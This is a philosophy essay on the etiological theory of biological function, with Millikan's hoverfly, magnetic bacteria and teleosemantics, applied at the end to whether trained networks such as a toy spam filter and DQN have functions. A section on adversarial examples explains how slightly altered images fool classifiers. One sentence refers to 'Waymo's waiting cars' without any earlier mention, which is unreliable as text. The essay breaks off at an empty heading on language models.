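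Yablo (2011) points out in *Naturalistic Reduction*, a handout for philosophy students, that Millikan's argument rests on a strong claim about what really explains reproductive success. He asks, "Why exactly isn't the quoverfly rule explanatory?" Millikan treats the gap in the quoverfly rule as an extra clause, but whether something is an extra clause depends on the vocabulary. Let "quurn" mean "turn as the hoverfly rule requires, unless the image is moving at 500 to 510 degrees a second, in which case rest". The quoverfly rule is then "quurn". The hoverfly rule becomes "quurn, unless the image is moving at 500 to 510 degrees a second, in which case turn", which makes it the rule with a clause that explains no past success.

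The trick comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

The trick is blocked only if turning is a more natural category than quurning, whatever words people have. Millikan openly assumes this. She relies on a real difference between natural properties and artificially assembled ones, or between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold, but she doesn't set out to defend it. She also distinguishes Kripke's problem from Goodman's. Goodman asked how anyone can know which properties are natural, whereas Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means one thing and not another. There could be a fact about what someone means even if it were hard to discover.

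The assumption is reasonable, and most of science relies on something like it. Even the argument from geometry depends on the laws of motion not changing at 500 degrees a second. But the assumption means that a record of past successes does not set the standard by itself, because the standard also depends on which properties are natural, and the record does not contain that information. The assumption also excludes only contrived rivals. If two natural properties always occurred together in the past, their naturalness cannot settle which of them mattered.

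### Functions that no ancestor had

Perhaps no hoverfly has ever seen an image at exactly 60 degrees moving at exactly 100 degrees a second. Millikan says a male who sees one now still has the purpose of turning 130 degrees. The general rule comes from his ancestors, the angle and speed come from his present situation, and together they imply the turn.

A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something learns to avoid anything with the same taste. It does not learn to avoid the place where it ate, foods that only look the same, or nesting material it collected shortly before. Millikan infers that rats have a specialised mechanism whose function is to make them follow a rule: if illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, the rule implies "do not eat what tastes like soap". Following this instruction is then one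 of the rat's biological purposes, even if no earlier rat ever fell ill after eating soap.

She gives the example of a circus poodle riding a bicycle. None of its ancestors rode one, but they did have mechanisms for learning whatever skills would get them fed, and in a circus those skills include cycling. Balancing on the bicycle is therefore one of the dog's biological purposes. The dog may also make the audience laugh, but only by accident.

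Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains the logic with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The example assumes that chameleons change colour for camouflage, though real ones may do it partly to signal to each other. The mechanism in the skin has a relational function, which means that it should produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. Its function is to produce a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than any particular colour. If the chameleon is sitting on a purple blanket, the mechanism has the function of producing purple, even if no chameleon has ever been purple.

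The purple pattern then has a derived function of its own, which is whatever the mechanism is supposed to achieve through the pattern. The pattern is supposed to hide the chameleon and so keep predators from eating it. Functions that the mechanism performs without the pattern are not functions of the pattern.

The mechanism behind a honeybee's dance has the function of producing dances that correspond to the position of a nectar source, so that other bees fly there and bring nectar back. A dance for a source to the southeast therefore has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever danced for that spot before.

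Millikan also uses derived functions to answer Kripke. People inherit a limited number of general mechanisms for learning and forming concepts, not a rule for "plus". When these mechanisms operate on ordinary arithmetic lessons, they produce a purpose, and that purpose is what the person means by "plus". Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what the mechanisms are and how the lessons lead to addition. Her answer therefore shows how there could be a fact about whether someone means plus or quus, but doesn't explain in any detail what makes it plus.

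### When fulfilling a function does harm

A purpose acquired in this way can be useless or even harmful to the animal. Suppose the rat's illness was an infection and the soap was harmless. The rat still has the purpose of avoiding soap, because the rule requires only that illness followed eating, even if the food didn't cause it. If the food was corn and there is nothing else to eat, the rat will starve while doing what its mechanism is for. Similarly, a hoverfly that correctly follows the turning rule when a bird passes may attract the bird's attention and get eaten.

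On the etiological theory, a mechanism's function depends on what helped often enough in the past, and the present case may be different. An animal can therefore meet the etiological standard while acting against its own welfare. Even if we could show that a creature in an unprecedented situation was doing exactly what selection had fitted it to do, we would need a separate argument to show that this was good for the creature or for anyone else.

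The etiological standard can also conflict with itself. Imagine that a male hoverfly meets females that cruise at 16 metres a second, twice the usual speed. The number 10 in his turning rule suits slower females, so if he follows the rule he will generally miss. He then succeeds by the proximal rule and fails by the distal one. Both rules are natural, and both help to explain how his ancestors bred. (Whether he is also malfunctioning depends on what Millikan calls Normal conditions, the conditions under which his ancestors performed the function.)

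On Millikan's account, the distal rule does not simply override the turning rule, even though the turning rule was only ever a means to it. A male shows competence at catching females only if he does it the way his ancestors did, which starts with following the turning rule. If a mutation makes him turn differently and he catches a fast female as a result, he has achieved his distal purpose by biological accident. Roloff notes more generally that the first appearance of a new trait has no selected function unless a mechanism that had already evolved produced it while performing its own function. Even a very useful innovation may therefore have no function until the organism's descendants inherit it.

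### Microwave ovens, democracy and a new shade of green

Philosophers have argued about unprecedented cases most often when discussing thought. Millikan, Neander and others use functions to explain how states of mind can be about things, an approach known as teleosemantics. Very roughly, on Millikan's version, a state in a frog's brain is about food if food had to be there for the state to help ancestral frogs feed.

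An obvious objection is that people can think about things that played no part in their ancestors' survival. Roloff traces this objection to Fred Dretske in 1986 and Christopher Peacocke in 1992. Justin Garson revived it in 2019 using the examples of microwave ovens and celebrities, because no mechanism evolved for responding to either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds future events, things that do not exist, and quarks. Quarks affect survival, but they are everywhere, so their presence can't explain why some ancestors did better than others.

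One response, which draws on Dretske's own work, is to count an individual's learning as a kind of selection. A brain state can then acquire the function of indicating microwave ovens during its owner's lifetime. This extends the relevant history, but that history is still finite, and the individual may later encounter something that was not in it.

Fabian Hundertmark raises a version of the objection about perception. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* includes his work among criticisms that historical theories fail to explain how creatures represent new states of affairs. His main target is Neander's theory, which covers only sensory perception, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Neander holds that a visual state represents red if the visual system has the function of producing that state in response to red.

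Suppose an animal has a neuron that fires 50 times a second in response to light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, 51 times a second at 510 nanometres, and proportionally in between. Suppose also that none of the animal's ancestors encountered light at 505 nanometres. They never responded to that wavelength, so it is hard to see how responding to it could be a function of the neuron. But the animal presumably sees this shade of green perfectly well when it encounters it today.

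One reply draws on another part of Neander's theory. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, describe the theory as combining causal relations, functions and second-order similarity, which is a match between two patterns of resemblance. Here, the more alike two firing rates are, the more alike the colours they represent. A rate of 50.5 lies between 50 and 51, so it should represent a wavelength between 500 and 510.

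Hundertmark argues that this does not solve the problem. If only the order matters, a rate of 50.5 could equally represent 502 or 505 nanometres, since both lie between the neighbouring values. Requiring equal steps would make the theory exclude any sense that responds unevenly to its stimulus. Hundertmark also rejects the kind of appeal to simplicity that Millikan's treatment of the quoverfly suggests.

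His own solution equates functions with the exercise of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. The ancestral neuron was disposed to respond in a regular way across the whole range, including wavelengths it never encountered. If this disposition made the difference, the neuron's function includes responding to 505 nanometres in the same regular way.

This seems the best of the replies for perception, because it draws on how the ancestral mechanism was built as well as on what happened to it. But the ancestral neuron also had a narrower disposition, to respond in this way only to the wavelengths that occurred, and a neuron with only that disposition would have led to the same offspring. Hundertmark therefore needs an account of difference-making that favours the wider disposition. Yablo's question to Millikan raised a similar problem. The proposal also makes it harder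 to criticise a shared blind spot. If the ancestral neurons would all have stayed silent at 505 nanometres, they had no disposition to respond there, and it is unclear why a neuron's silence there today would be an error.

Roloff's reply covers thought in general. Perhaps the mechanisms that form concepts have the relational function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across and using it to collect information about that thing. When someone first hears about democracy, their function is to produce a concept of democracy, and that concept has the derived function of collecting information about democracies. Roloff concludes that the problem of novel contents "just disappears".

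Garson accepts that derived functions can set a standard for some new cases, but he thinks that they are an ad hoc addition to the theory and cover only a limited range of cases. A bee can indicate a new place by varying the angle of its dance, but no such variation would make the dance about communism. Roloff answers both objections well. The bee's dance is limited because it is a system for indicating where nectar is, and other mechanisms with relational functions can be far more flexible. Derived functions are not ad hoc, because to say that a chameleon's skin should now turn purple is only to apply the skin's relational function to the blanket, so anyone who accepts that some functions are relational has already accepted derived ones.

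Roloff's reply shows that a function can be new, but it does less to settle which new function an item has. Someone might first hear about democracy in a lesson on ancient Athens that is mostly about voting. She has come across democracy, Athens and voting all at once, so "a concept of whatever the person has just come across" could be a concept of any of the three. Millikan's later work supplies part of an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she supposes that people have innate mechanisms tuned to particular sorts of thing, such as faces or animal species, each with its own principles for recognising them. That is plausible for faces, but less so for forms of government.

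The relational function can have a gap, like the hoverfly's rule. If no chameleon ever sat on anything purple, the history of chameleons fits both "match whatever you are sitting on" and "match whatever you are sitting on unless it is purple, and in that case turn green". A derived function applies a general rule to a new case, but Millikan's assumption about natural properties is what makes the rule general enough to cover that case. Roloff's reply therefore works only for someone who accepts that assumption.

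A further objection to the theory of derived functions involves drugs. Normally, when an action leads to a reward, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections between neurons that led to the action. Amphetamines, alcohol and nicotine make the brain release dopamine whether or not there is a reward, and so strengthen whatever connections led to taking the drug. Garson and David Papineau argued in 2019 that these connections can't have derived functions, because the learning system did not produce them in its normal way. They prefer a broader theory, in which the connections gain a function directly from selection within the brain.

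Roloff replies that the connections do have derived functions, because Millikan's definition requires only that an item's production should approximate the normal process "in some undefined degree". She has good reason to be lenient. If a belief had a function only when it had been produced entirely normally, false beliefs would have none and, under the theory, could not fail at anything. But the leniency leaves the theory vague about the cases in dispute. In an unprecedented situation, a mechanism may work in a way that only partly resembles how it worked before, and neither Millikan nor Roloff says how close the resemblance must be for its products to have a function.

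## Is failure in unfamiliar surroundings a malfunction?

On the etiological theory, an item can fail to perform its function because it is defective, which is a malfunction, or because it is intact but its surroundings differ from those that shaped it, which is a mismatch. For example, a trout's gills stop supplying oxygen when the trout lies on a riverbank, even though nothing is wrong with the gills. People tend to say "it doesn't work" in both cases, which makes it easy to attempt the wrong repair.

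### Normal conditions

Ruth Millikan distinguishes malfunction from other failures using what she calls Normal conditions. *Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett 2017) reports her definition of a Normal condition as one that must be mentioned in describing how an item properly performs its function. To find these conditions, we look at the occasions when the item's ancestors did the thing that explains its existence, and ask what had to be true for them to succeed. Those occasions may have been rare, so a Normal condition need not be typical. Few sperm reach an egg, for example, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for what sperm do.

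A male hoverfly that follows his turning rule and misses unusually fast females is therefore intact but mismatched to his situation. Any explanation of how his ancestors caught females must include how fast those females flew, so that speed is one of his Normal conditions.

Malfunction is hard to separate from failure due to unfamiliar surroundings, because earlier surroundings cause many defects. Sullivan-Bissett imagines a heart that cannot pump without artificial help because radiation disturbed the genes that build it. She says this heart is malfunctioning. Millikan would say that it developed under conditions that were not Normal, and doubts that true malfunction happens often, if at all.

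A rough way to tell a malfunction from a failure caused by unfamiliar surroundings is to put the item, as it now is, back into its Normal conditions and see whether it works. The hoverfly catches females again once they slow down, while the irradiated heart still fails in an ordinary body under ordinary conditions. We need some care in deciding what counts as a Normal condition. An adult will not suckle like a baby, but Sullivan-Bissett points out that an adult's situation is not Normal for suckling, so losing the instinct is not a defect.

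Some writers use "mismatch" more broadly. In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, Cofnas (2016) applies it to any environmental change that prevents or impairs the effect for which selection favoured a trait. This includes exposure to thalidomide in the womb, which stunts a child's arms. By the test above, the arms are defective, even though a mismatch caused the defect. His example of the peppered moth fits the narrower sense. Pale wings hid English moths on lichen-covered trees until factory smoke killed the lichen, but the moths still developed normally.

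Cofnas also separates mismatch from harm. Mice that live where there are no cats have escape mechanisms that never serve their function, and the mice are better off. In a more debatable example, a house cat learns to shake its owner's hand for treats, and Cofnas says its learning mechanism is failing at its function of connecting hunting with eating. Millikan reached the opposite conclusion about the cycling poodle because she describes the function of its learning mechanisms more broadly, as getting the dog fed. Whether the surroundings count as a mismatch therefore depends on how broadly we describe the function.

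### Dretske's bacteria

The philosopher Fred Dretske made a bacterium the standard example of this problem in 1986. Some aquatic bacteria contain magnetic crystals called magnetosomes. They live in the oxygen-poor zone where mud meets water, and oxygen-rich water poisons them. Kirschvink explains in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* how they get back when something stirs up the mud. The crystals passively align the cell with the earth's magnetic field, and it swims along the field towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the field dips downward, so swimming north takes the bacterium down to the mud.

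The dip is steep. If we treat the earth as a simple bar magnet, the field's angle below the horizontal, I, depends on magnetic latitude λ:

tan I = 2 tan λ

At 45 degrees north, the field slopes downward at about 63 degrees (tan I = 2), so a bacterium that swims one millimetre along it sinks about 0.9 millimetres. At 45 degrees south, the field slopes upward at the same angle. If we move the bacterium there, it climbs about 0.9 millimetres for every millimetre it swims, into the water that poisons it. Cofnas notes that species native to the south have their magnets reversed and get down by swimming south.

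The moved bacterium is not defective, since it would dive again if we took it home. Philosophers disagree about whether it has made a mistake.

Cofnas says that the magnet's pull misrepresents the direction of oxygen-poor water when the bacterium is in the south. He uses Millikan's theory of what inner states are about, which she applies to the frog and its food. The function of the bacterium's swimming mechanism is to reach oxygen-poor water, and following the magnet achieves this only if such water lies in the direction of the pull. On this theory, the pull therefore represents the direction of oxygen-poor water.

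But perhaps the magnetosome's function is only to indicate magnetic north, which it still does correctly in the south. Dretske took this possibility seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with another of his examples, in which someone holds a bar magnet near the bacterium and leads it up to its death. The ancestors' magnets indicated the mud only by indicating north, so selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other. A second sense would not settle which function the bacterium's inner state has, because if the bacterium could also find the mud by detecting dim light, that function might be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

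Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so its state could not be about just a fixed list of nearby cues. Bacteria that cannot learn this way could not misrepresent anything. The requirement seems too strict, because it would also rule out errors by inborn senses. Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

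A third view is that the magnet represents nothing and just turns the cell, as wind turns a weathervane. On this view, the bacterium's death is only a mismatch between the bacterium and its surroundings. This is plausible for bacteria, but the difficulty remains in other cases. A person who looks at a chair across the room sees the chair rather than a pattern of light on the retina, and a theory of representation has to explain why.

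The verdicts differ over what the bacterium's inner state represents, if anything, but none implies that its magnet is broken. Mismatch and misrepresentation can also occur together, and Cofnas thinks they do in the moved bacterium.

The philosopher John Haugeland denied that biology could support a distinction between mistakes and malfunctions. He imagined a bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most are poisonous. If it rejects a rare harmless one, he argued, nothing justifies saying it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, replies that the bird does make a mistake, since it behaves as if the world were different from how it is. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* similarly argues that organisms' mistakes are not just a kind of malfunction.

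Toribio calls the bird's mistake "mindless misrepresentation" and distinguishes it from culpable error. Her example of culpable error is a logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and still says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask him for his reasons and tell him he should have done better, but it would be odd to say this to the bird.

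Another bacterium shows that behaviour alone may not reveal whether something is defective. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes one in New England that responds to high oxygen by swimming towards magnetic south. By the standard of the usual northern species, its magnet is backwards. But if its own ancestors survived because they swam that way, the magnet is working as it should.

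### Four ways of going wrong

Biologists recognise ways of going wrong besides malfunction and mismatch. Matthewson and Griffiths, in *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), derive four from two sources of biological standards. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, describes their examples:

- Mechanism failure: a strain of mouse has faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, and becomes obese.
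- An abNormal environment: male glow-worms fail to find mates in places with heavy light pollution.
- An inhospitable environment: a monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces few seeds, which is the best it can do there.
- Heuristic failure: a water flea's young grow costly spikes because their mother met many predators, and then few predators appear.

Mechanism failure and abNormal environments are failures when judged by evolutionary history. The other two are failures when judged by fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants. The glow-worms are mismatched, because their mate-finding mechanism is working outside the conditions that shaped it. The monkey flower is unlucky but not mismatched, because its ancestors also encountered poor ground. Waymo's waiting cars are more like the glow-worms than the mice, because their procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

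The water flea is harder to classify. Matthewson and Griffiths treat its spikes as a good bet that lost. Cofnas discusses a similar flea that grows a hard shell when it detects a chemical that predators give off. He says the flea misrepresents its environment if the chemical is present without predators. Both descriptions can be right, because a good bet can rest on a false signal. But if false signals were common throughout the flea's history, a false signal does not make its surroundings unfamiliar.

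Veit also reports Peter Schwartz's objection that disease requires something to be wrong with an organism, whereas three of the four ways only involve something going wrong for it. Of the four, Schwartz accepts only mechanism failure as a necessary condition for disease. Veit defends the broader list as a biological basis for judgements about disease. Matthewson and Griffiths use carbon monoxide poisoning as a human example of an abNormal environment, since every mechanism of the victim's body may be working as selection shaped it. Doctors are right to treat the victim, so a condition can need medical attention without having begun as a malfunction. But Schwartz's distinction between "with" and "for" is the right way to decide what has malfunctioned.

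### Can the theory allow defects at all?

Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that the etiological theory cannot allow for malfunction. As Sullivan-Bissett presents his argument, the theory makes five claims about a trait T with the function of doing F:

1. Past instances of T did F.
2. T was heritable.
3. Doing F helped organisms with T to meet the demands of their environment better than organisms without it.
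4. Those organisms therefore reproduced more.
5. As a result, T persisted or spread.

Davies asks whether "T", in the case of the peppered moths, refers to wing colour in general or only to the dark colour that succeeded on sooty trees. If it refers to wing colour in general, the theory gives functions to the wrong things, since even pale wings would have the function of hiding moths on soot. If it refers only to the successful variant, an item without the successful property is not a T. A heart that cannot pump would then not belong to the type whose function is pumping, so it could not fail at that function. Davies concludes that malfunctions defined by history "are impossible".

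Sullivan-Bissett replies that Davies's argument does not apply to damage that happens after a heart has formed. A heart that could pump when it formed belonged to the successful type, and Davies gives no argument that it must keep the ability to remain a member. Hearts that never worked are a harder case, and for these she adds a condition about structure. An item has the function of doing F if it has one of a certain range of structures and descends from an item that also had one, did F and was selected for doing so. Some structures in the range enable an item to do F, and others do not.

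Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a gene called TBX5 often leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ is still close enough to a working heart to count as a defective one. If development produced only a lump of tissue, the lump would not be a heart and would have no function to fail at.

The weakness is that someone has to specify how wide the range is. Sullivan-Bissett says it covers a "reasonable attempt" to produce a heart, and admits that this is vague in the abstract. She also cites a simpler reply by Maarten Franssen: selection can favour a type because of its members' average contribution, so hearts can have a successful history even if some of them never pumped. Franssen's reply seems enough to defeat the claim that malfunction is impossible, though we would still need something like Sullivan-Bissett's range to tell a bad heart from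 a lump.

Even if Davies were right, his argument would not rule out mismatch. Pale wings on a sooty tree still have the colour that once hid moths, and the moved bacterium still has a magnet that pulls it north. The wings and the magnet have each kept the property that selection favoured, so they can have a function and fail to perform it because they are in the wrong surroundings.

### Adversarial examples

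An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a trained network get it wrong. A classifier may label a photograph "dog" and then label an almost identical version "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such errors, though they look like faults in the network, can come from patterns that did predict the labels in training.

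They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are only two labels, and y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over the training distribution. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst small change, δ, to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

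A faint texture that scores 0.2 in favour of the right label on every image is useful. But if an attacker can lower that score by 0.5 without visibly changing the image, it falls to −0.3 and favours the wrong label, so the texture is not robust. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalise a network for relying on such a texture.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters took each training image, picked a class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, most of the new labels were wrong, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "horse". A new network trained only on these images still labelled about 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave about 95%.

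A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The experimenters shifted every label by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would then label every ordinary photograph of a dog "frog". The new network still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also predicts the true classes.

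Later work limits this reading without overturning it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed otherwise. Also in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the randomly relabelled images, though he did not find this in the version with shifted labels.

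Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features in networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of images. The features were much less useful there, which suggests that they are shortcuts suited to learning from labels. This counts against the claim that the network has discovered something about cats that people cannot see. But the features did help in the classifier's own training, which is the training that matters for deciding whether its error is a mismatch.

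An adversarial example that exploits a useful feature resembles Dretske's bar magnet. In both cases, an intact system follows a cue that used to be reliable, but someone has separated the cue from what it indicated. The altered image may be very close to a training image pixel by pixel, but training included few or no images whose faint textures had been deliberately reversed. If training gave the classifier the function of recognising cats, its error is a mismatch rather than a malfunction.

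Nakkiran's cases are less clear. A quirk that never helped the network classify anything resembles a blind spot shared by every hoverfly, which Millikan counts as falling short of the fly's purpose. We could call the quirk a defect in the design that training produced. But the network has not been damaged since training, and restoring it from a saved copy would restore the quirk too.

### Matching the repair to the failure

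The magnetic bacteria provide a case for each combination of system and surroundings. Suppose that some northern bacteria have developed with their magnets reversed by accident:

| | Familiar surroundings (north) | Unfamiliar surroundings (south) |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact system (usual magnet)** | Swims down to the mud. It needs no repair. | Swims up into the oxygen. Take it home, or adapt it by reversing its magnet. |
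| **Defective system (magnet reversed by accident)** | Swims up into the oxygen. Correct the magnet. | Swims down to the mud by luck. If it must go home, correct the magnet as well. |

When a trained network fails in unfamiliar situations, developers can restrict it to situations like those in training or adapt it, usually by training it further. For example, they often train image classifiers on adversarial examples. If a fault has corrupted the network's parameters, however, the remedy is to restore a saved copy, and collecting more varied training data would be a waste of effort.

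The lucky bacterium's fault is the hardest to notice because the bacterium does well where we are observing it. It would swim up into the oxygen if we corrected its magnet while it was in the south, or if we took it home without correcting the magnet. Similarly, a damaged network could pass a test in unfamiliar surroundings because its fault happened to cancel the effect of the new surroundings. Running both the network and its saved copy on familiar cases would reveal the damage, if the fault affects those cases too.

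## Do trained networks have functions that their training gave them?

If training gives a classifier the function of recognising cats, its errors on doctored photographs can count as mismatches. But philosophers developed the etiological theory for things like hearts, which exist because their owners' ancestors bred, and a network has no ancestors. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, start more or less random, and training changes them until the outputs improve. Some philosophers think this history is enough to give a network functions. Others reply that a network is an artefact, like a corkscrew, and that artefacts get their functions from people.

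### Survival without offspring

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that an item can acquire a function without being copied, if it outlasted its rivals because of something it did. Its function is then to do that thing.

Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between neurons. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, over the next few months most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the patch comes off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens blinded in both eyes keep the usual proportion of neurons that respond to either eye. The synapses that serve the working eye must therefore be driving out the others. Although synapses do not reproduce, he holds that the survivors have acquired the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain,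 because they survived by carrying it.

People accept the etiological theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why an item is there and allows for items that fail to perform their functions. Garson argues that it does all this equally well for synapses, so he sees no reason to require that items with functions be copied. Millikan could reach a similar result through derived functions, though Garson considers this extra step unnecessary. On her account, the synapses would derive their functions from the brain's capacity to select them, which presumably evolved to adapt animals to their surroundings and does so through the synapses it selects.

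On his account, a trait does not have a function just because it helps something last. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of the rocks, because they do not normally affect one another's chances of lasting and so are not a population in his terms.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends functions to learning in a different way. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains that Shea had to deal with a problem in Larry Wright's original definition, which counts too many effects as functions. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, yet nobody thinks that the leak is for poisoning people. Shea lists particular processes that can give a feature a function by stabilising it because of its effects, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking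 for a single condition that excludes cases like the leak. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about an outcome reliably in varied circumstances.

### A spam filter with three weights

Butlin describes what selection and learning have in common as five elements. A very small spam filter has all of them.

The filter gives each email a score:

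s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the email contains "prize", "meeting" and "jackpot" respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. The target score, y, is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine email. After each email, training changes every weight by gradient descent, which moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + 0.5 · (y − s) · xᵢ

The five elements are then:

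- An entity with features that can persist or change: the filter, with its three weights.
- An environment: the collection of labelled emails.
- Inputs from the environment: the words in each email.
- Outputs that affect the environment: the scores. (This is the loosest fit, since all that a score affects is the error.)
- Feedback that determines which features persist: the difference between the target and the score.

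Suppose the weights start at 0, 0 and 0.3, and training alternates between a spam email containing only "prize" and a genuine email containing "prize" and "meeting". The spam scores 0, which is 1 too low, so the weight on "prize" rises to 0.5. The genuine email then scores 0.5, which is 0.5 too high, so the weights on "prize" and "meeting" each fall by 0.25. After one round they are 0.25 and −0.25, and after two they are 0.4375 and −0.4375. They approach 1 and −1, where both emails get the right score and the weights stop changing.

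By Shea's standard, the function of the weight on "prize" is to raise the scores of emails like the spam, because feedback stabilised the weight for doing so. The function of the weight on "meeting" is to cancel that effect in genuine emails.

The weight on "jackpot" is still 0.3, because neither email contained the word, so x₃ was always 0. The weight lasted through training, but not because of anything it did, so training has given it no function. If the filter later receives a spam email whose only telling word is "jackpot", the email will score 0.3, and the filter will miss it if the threshold is 0.5. No weight will have malfunctioned, but whether the filter as a whole has failed at a function depends on whether training gave it the function of detecting spam, or only of sorting emails that contain the words it trained on. Both fit its history, as the two turning rules fitted the hoverfly's,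 and preferring the wider function relies on the same assumption about natural categories.

### Directed steps and missing rivals

Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, and selection then favours those that do. Gradient descent instead calculates which small changes would reduce the network's error and makes those. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but they don't think it matters to a theory of function. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

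They seem to be right. If mutations had somehow been biased towards better hearts, hearts would have improved faster, but they would still have persisted because they pumped blood. Direction affects where new variants come from, while function depends on why they stay. The filter's first step moved the weight on "prize" to 0.5 before the filter had ever used that value, so at that moment the value had no past success to its credit. By the end of training, the weight stays near 1 because values near 1 have been giving the right scores. (The last adjustments before training stops will never have been tried, but in a settled network they are tiny.)

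The lack of rivals is a bigger problem, at least on Garson's theory. Under Hebb's rule, two neurons become more likely to fire together if one has often activated the other. This can strengthen a synapse without any competition, so Garson concludes that Hebb's rule by itself creates no new functions. Gradient descent also works without competition, since it adjusts a single set of weights and no other filter disappears when this one improves. Strictly applied, Garson's theory would therefore imply that the filter's weights have no functions. He presents it as a theory of biological functions only, so he could accept this result.

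But weights within a network do affect how much each other grows. Suppose the filter has settled and its developers add a weight, starting at zero, for "winner", a word that appears in exactly the same emails as "prize". The scores are already right, so the error is zero and the new weight stays at zero. If "winner" had been there from the start, training would have divided the weight between the two words. This is close to the interaction that Garson requires, though nothing gets eliminated.

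Reinforcement learning fits Garson's theory better. He accepts that trial and error gives an animal's behaviour new functions. If an animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever, and only pulling the lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement often have it write several answers to one question, then make the answers that scored well more probable. This lowers the total probability of the other answers by the same amount, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

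Appealing to derived functions avoids the dispute about rivals. People designed training algorithms to produce networks with low error, so those networks can have derived functions whether the algorithm's steps are random or directed. Butlin adds that every real learning process has a function of its own, from either evolution or design. However, a network's derived functions then depend partly on what people wanted the algorithm for.

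### Parts with functions and systems with goals

A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Butlin argues that a system whose parts have functions may also have no goals, and that only systems with goals are agents. He compares two networks. AlexNet (2012) learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which the feedback on each photograph includes the correct answer. DQN (2015) learned to play Atari video games through reinforcement learning, from the pixels on the screen and the score.

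DQN estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. This estimate is written Q(s, a). After each action, training moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that in a game, opening a door scores 10 points and ends the game, and picking up the key scores nothing. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. When the program first opens the door, the error is 10 and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The program has learned a positive value for picking up the key, which scores nothing itself, because having the key makes it possible to open the door.

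Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value". On his criterion, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that uses information about how its outputs affect its later inputs and that tends to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet does not meet this criterion, because its labels do not affect which photograph comes next and its training corrects each label separately.

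The criterion requires learning, so a program that plans a route on a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. DQN remains an agent after its developers stop training it, since its learning still explains what it does. But if they trained a second network by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves exactly, the copy would not be an agent, and Butlin accepts this consequence. The value of picking up the key explains the copy's behaviour only because it shaped DQN's moves, which then became the copy's training data.

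Butlin's criterion also excludes models trained only to predict text. During training, such a model assigns probabilities to the next word of a passage and then receives the actual word. Its predictions don't affect the text that follows. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it was not trained to take advantage of this. He therefore concluded in 2022 that models such as GPT-3 were not agents.

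### Language models trained on long tasks

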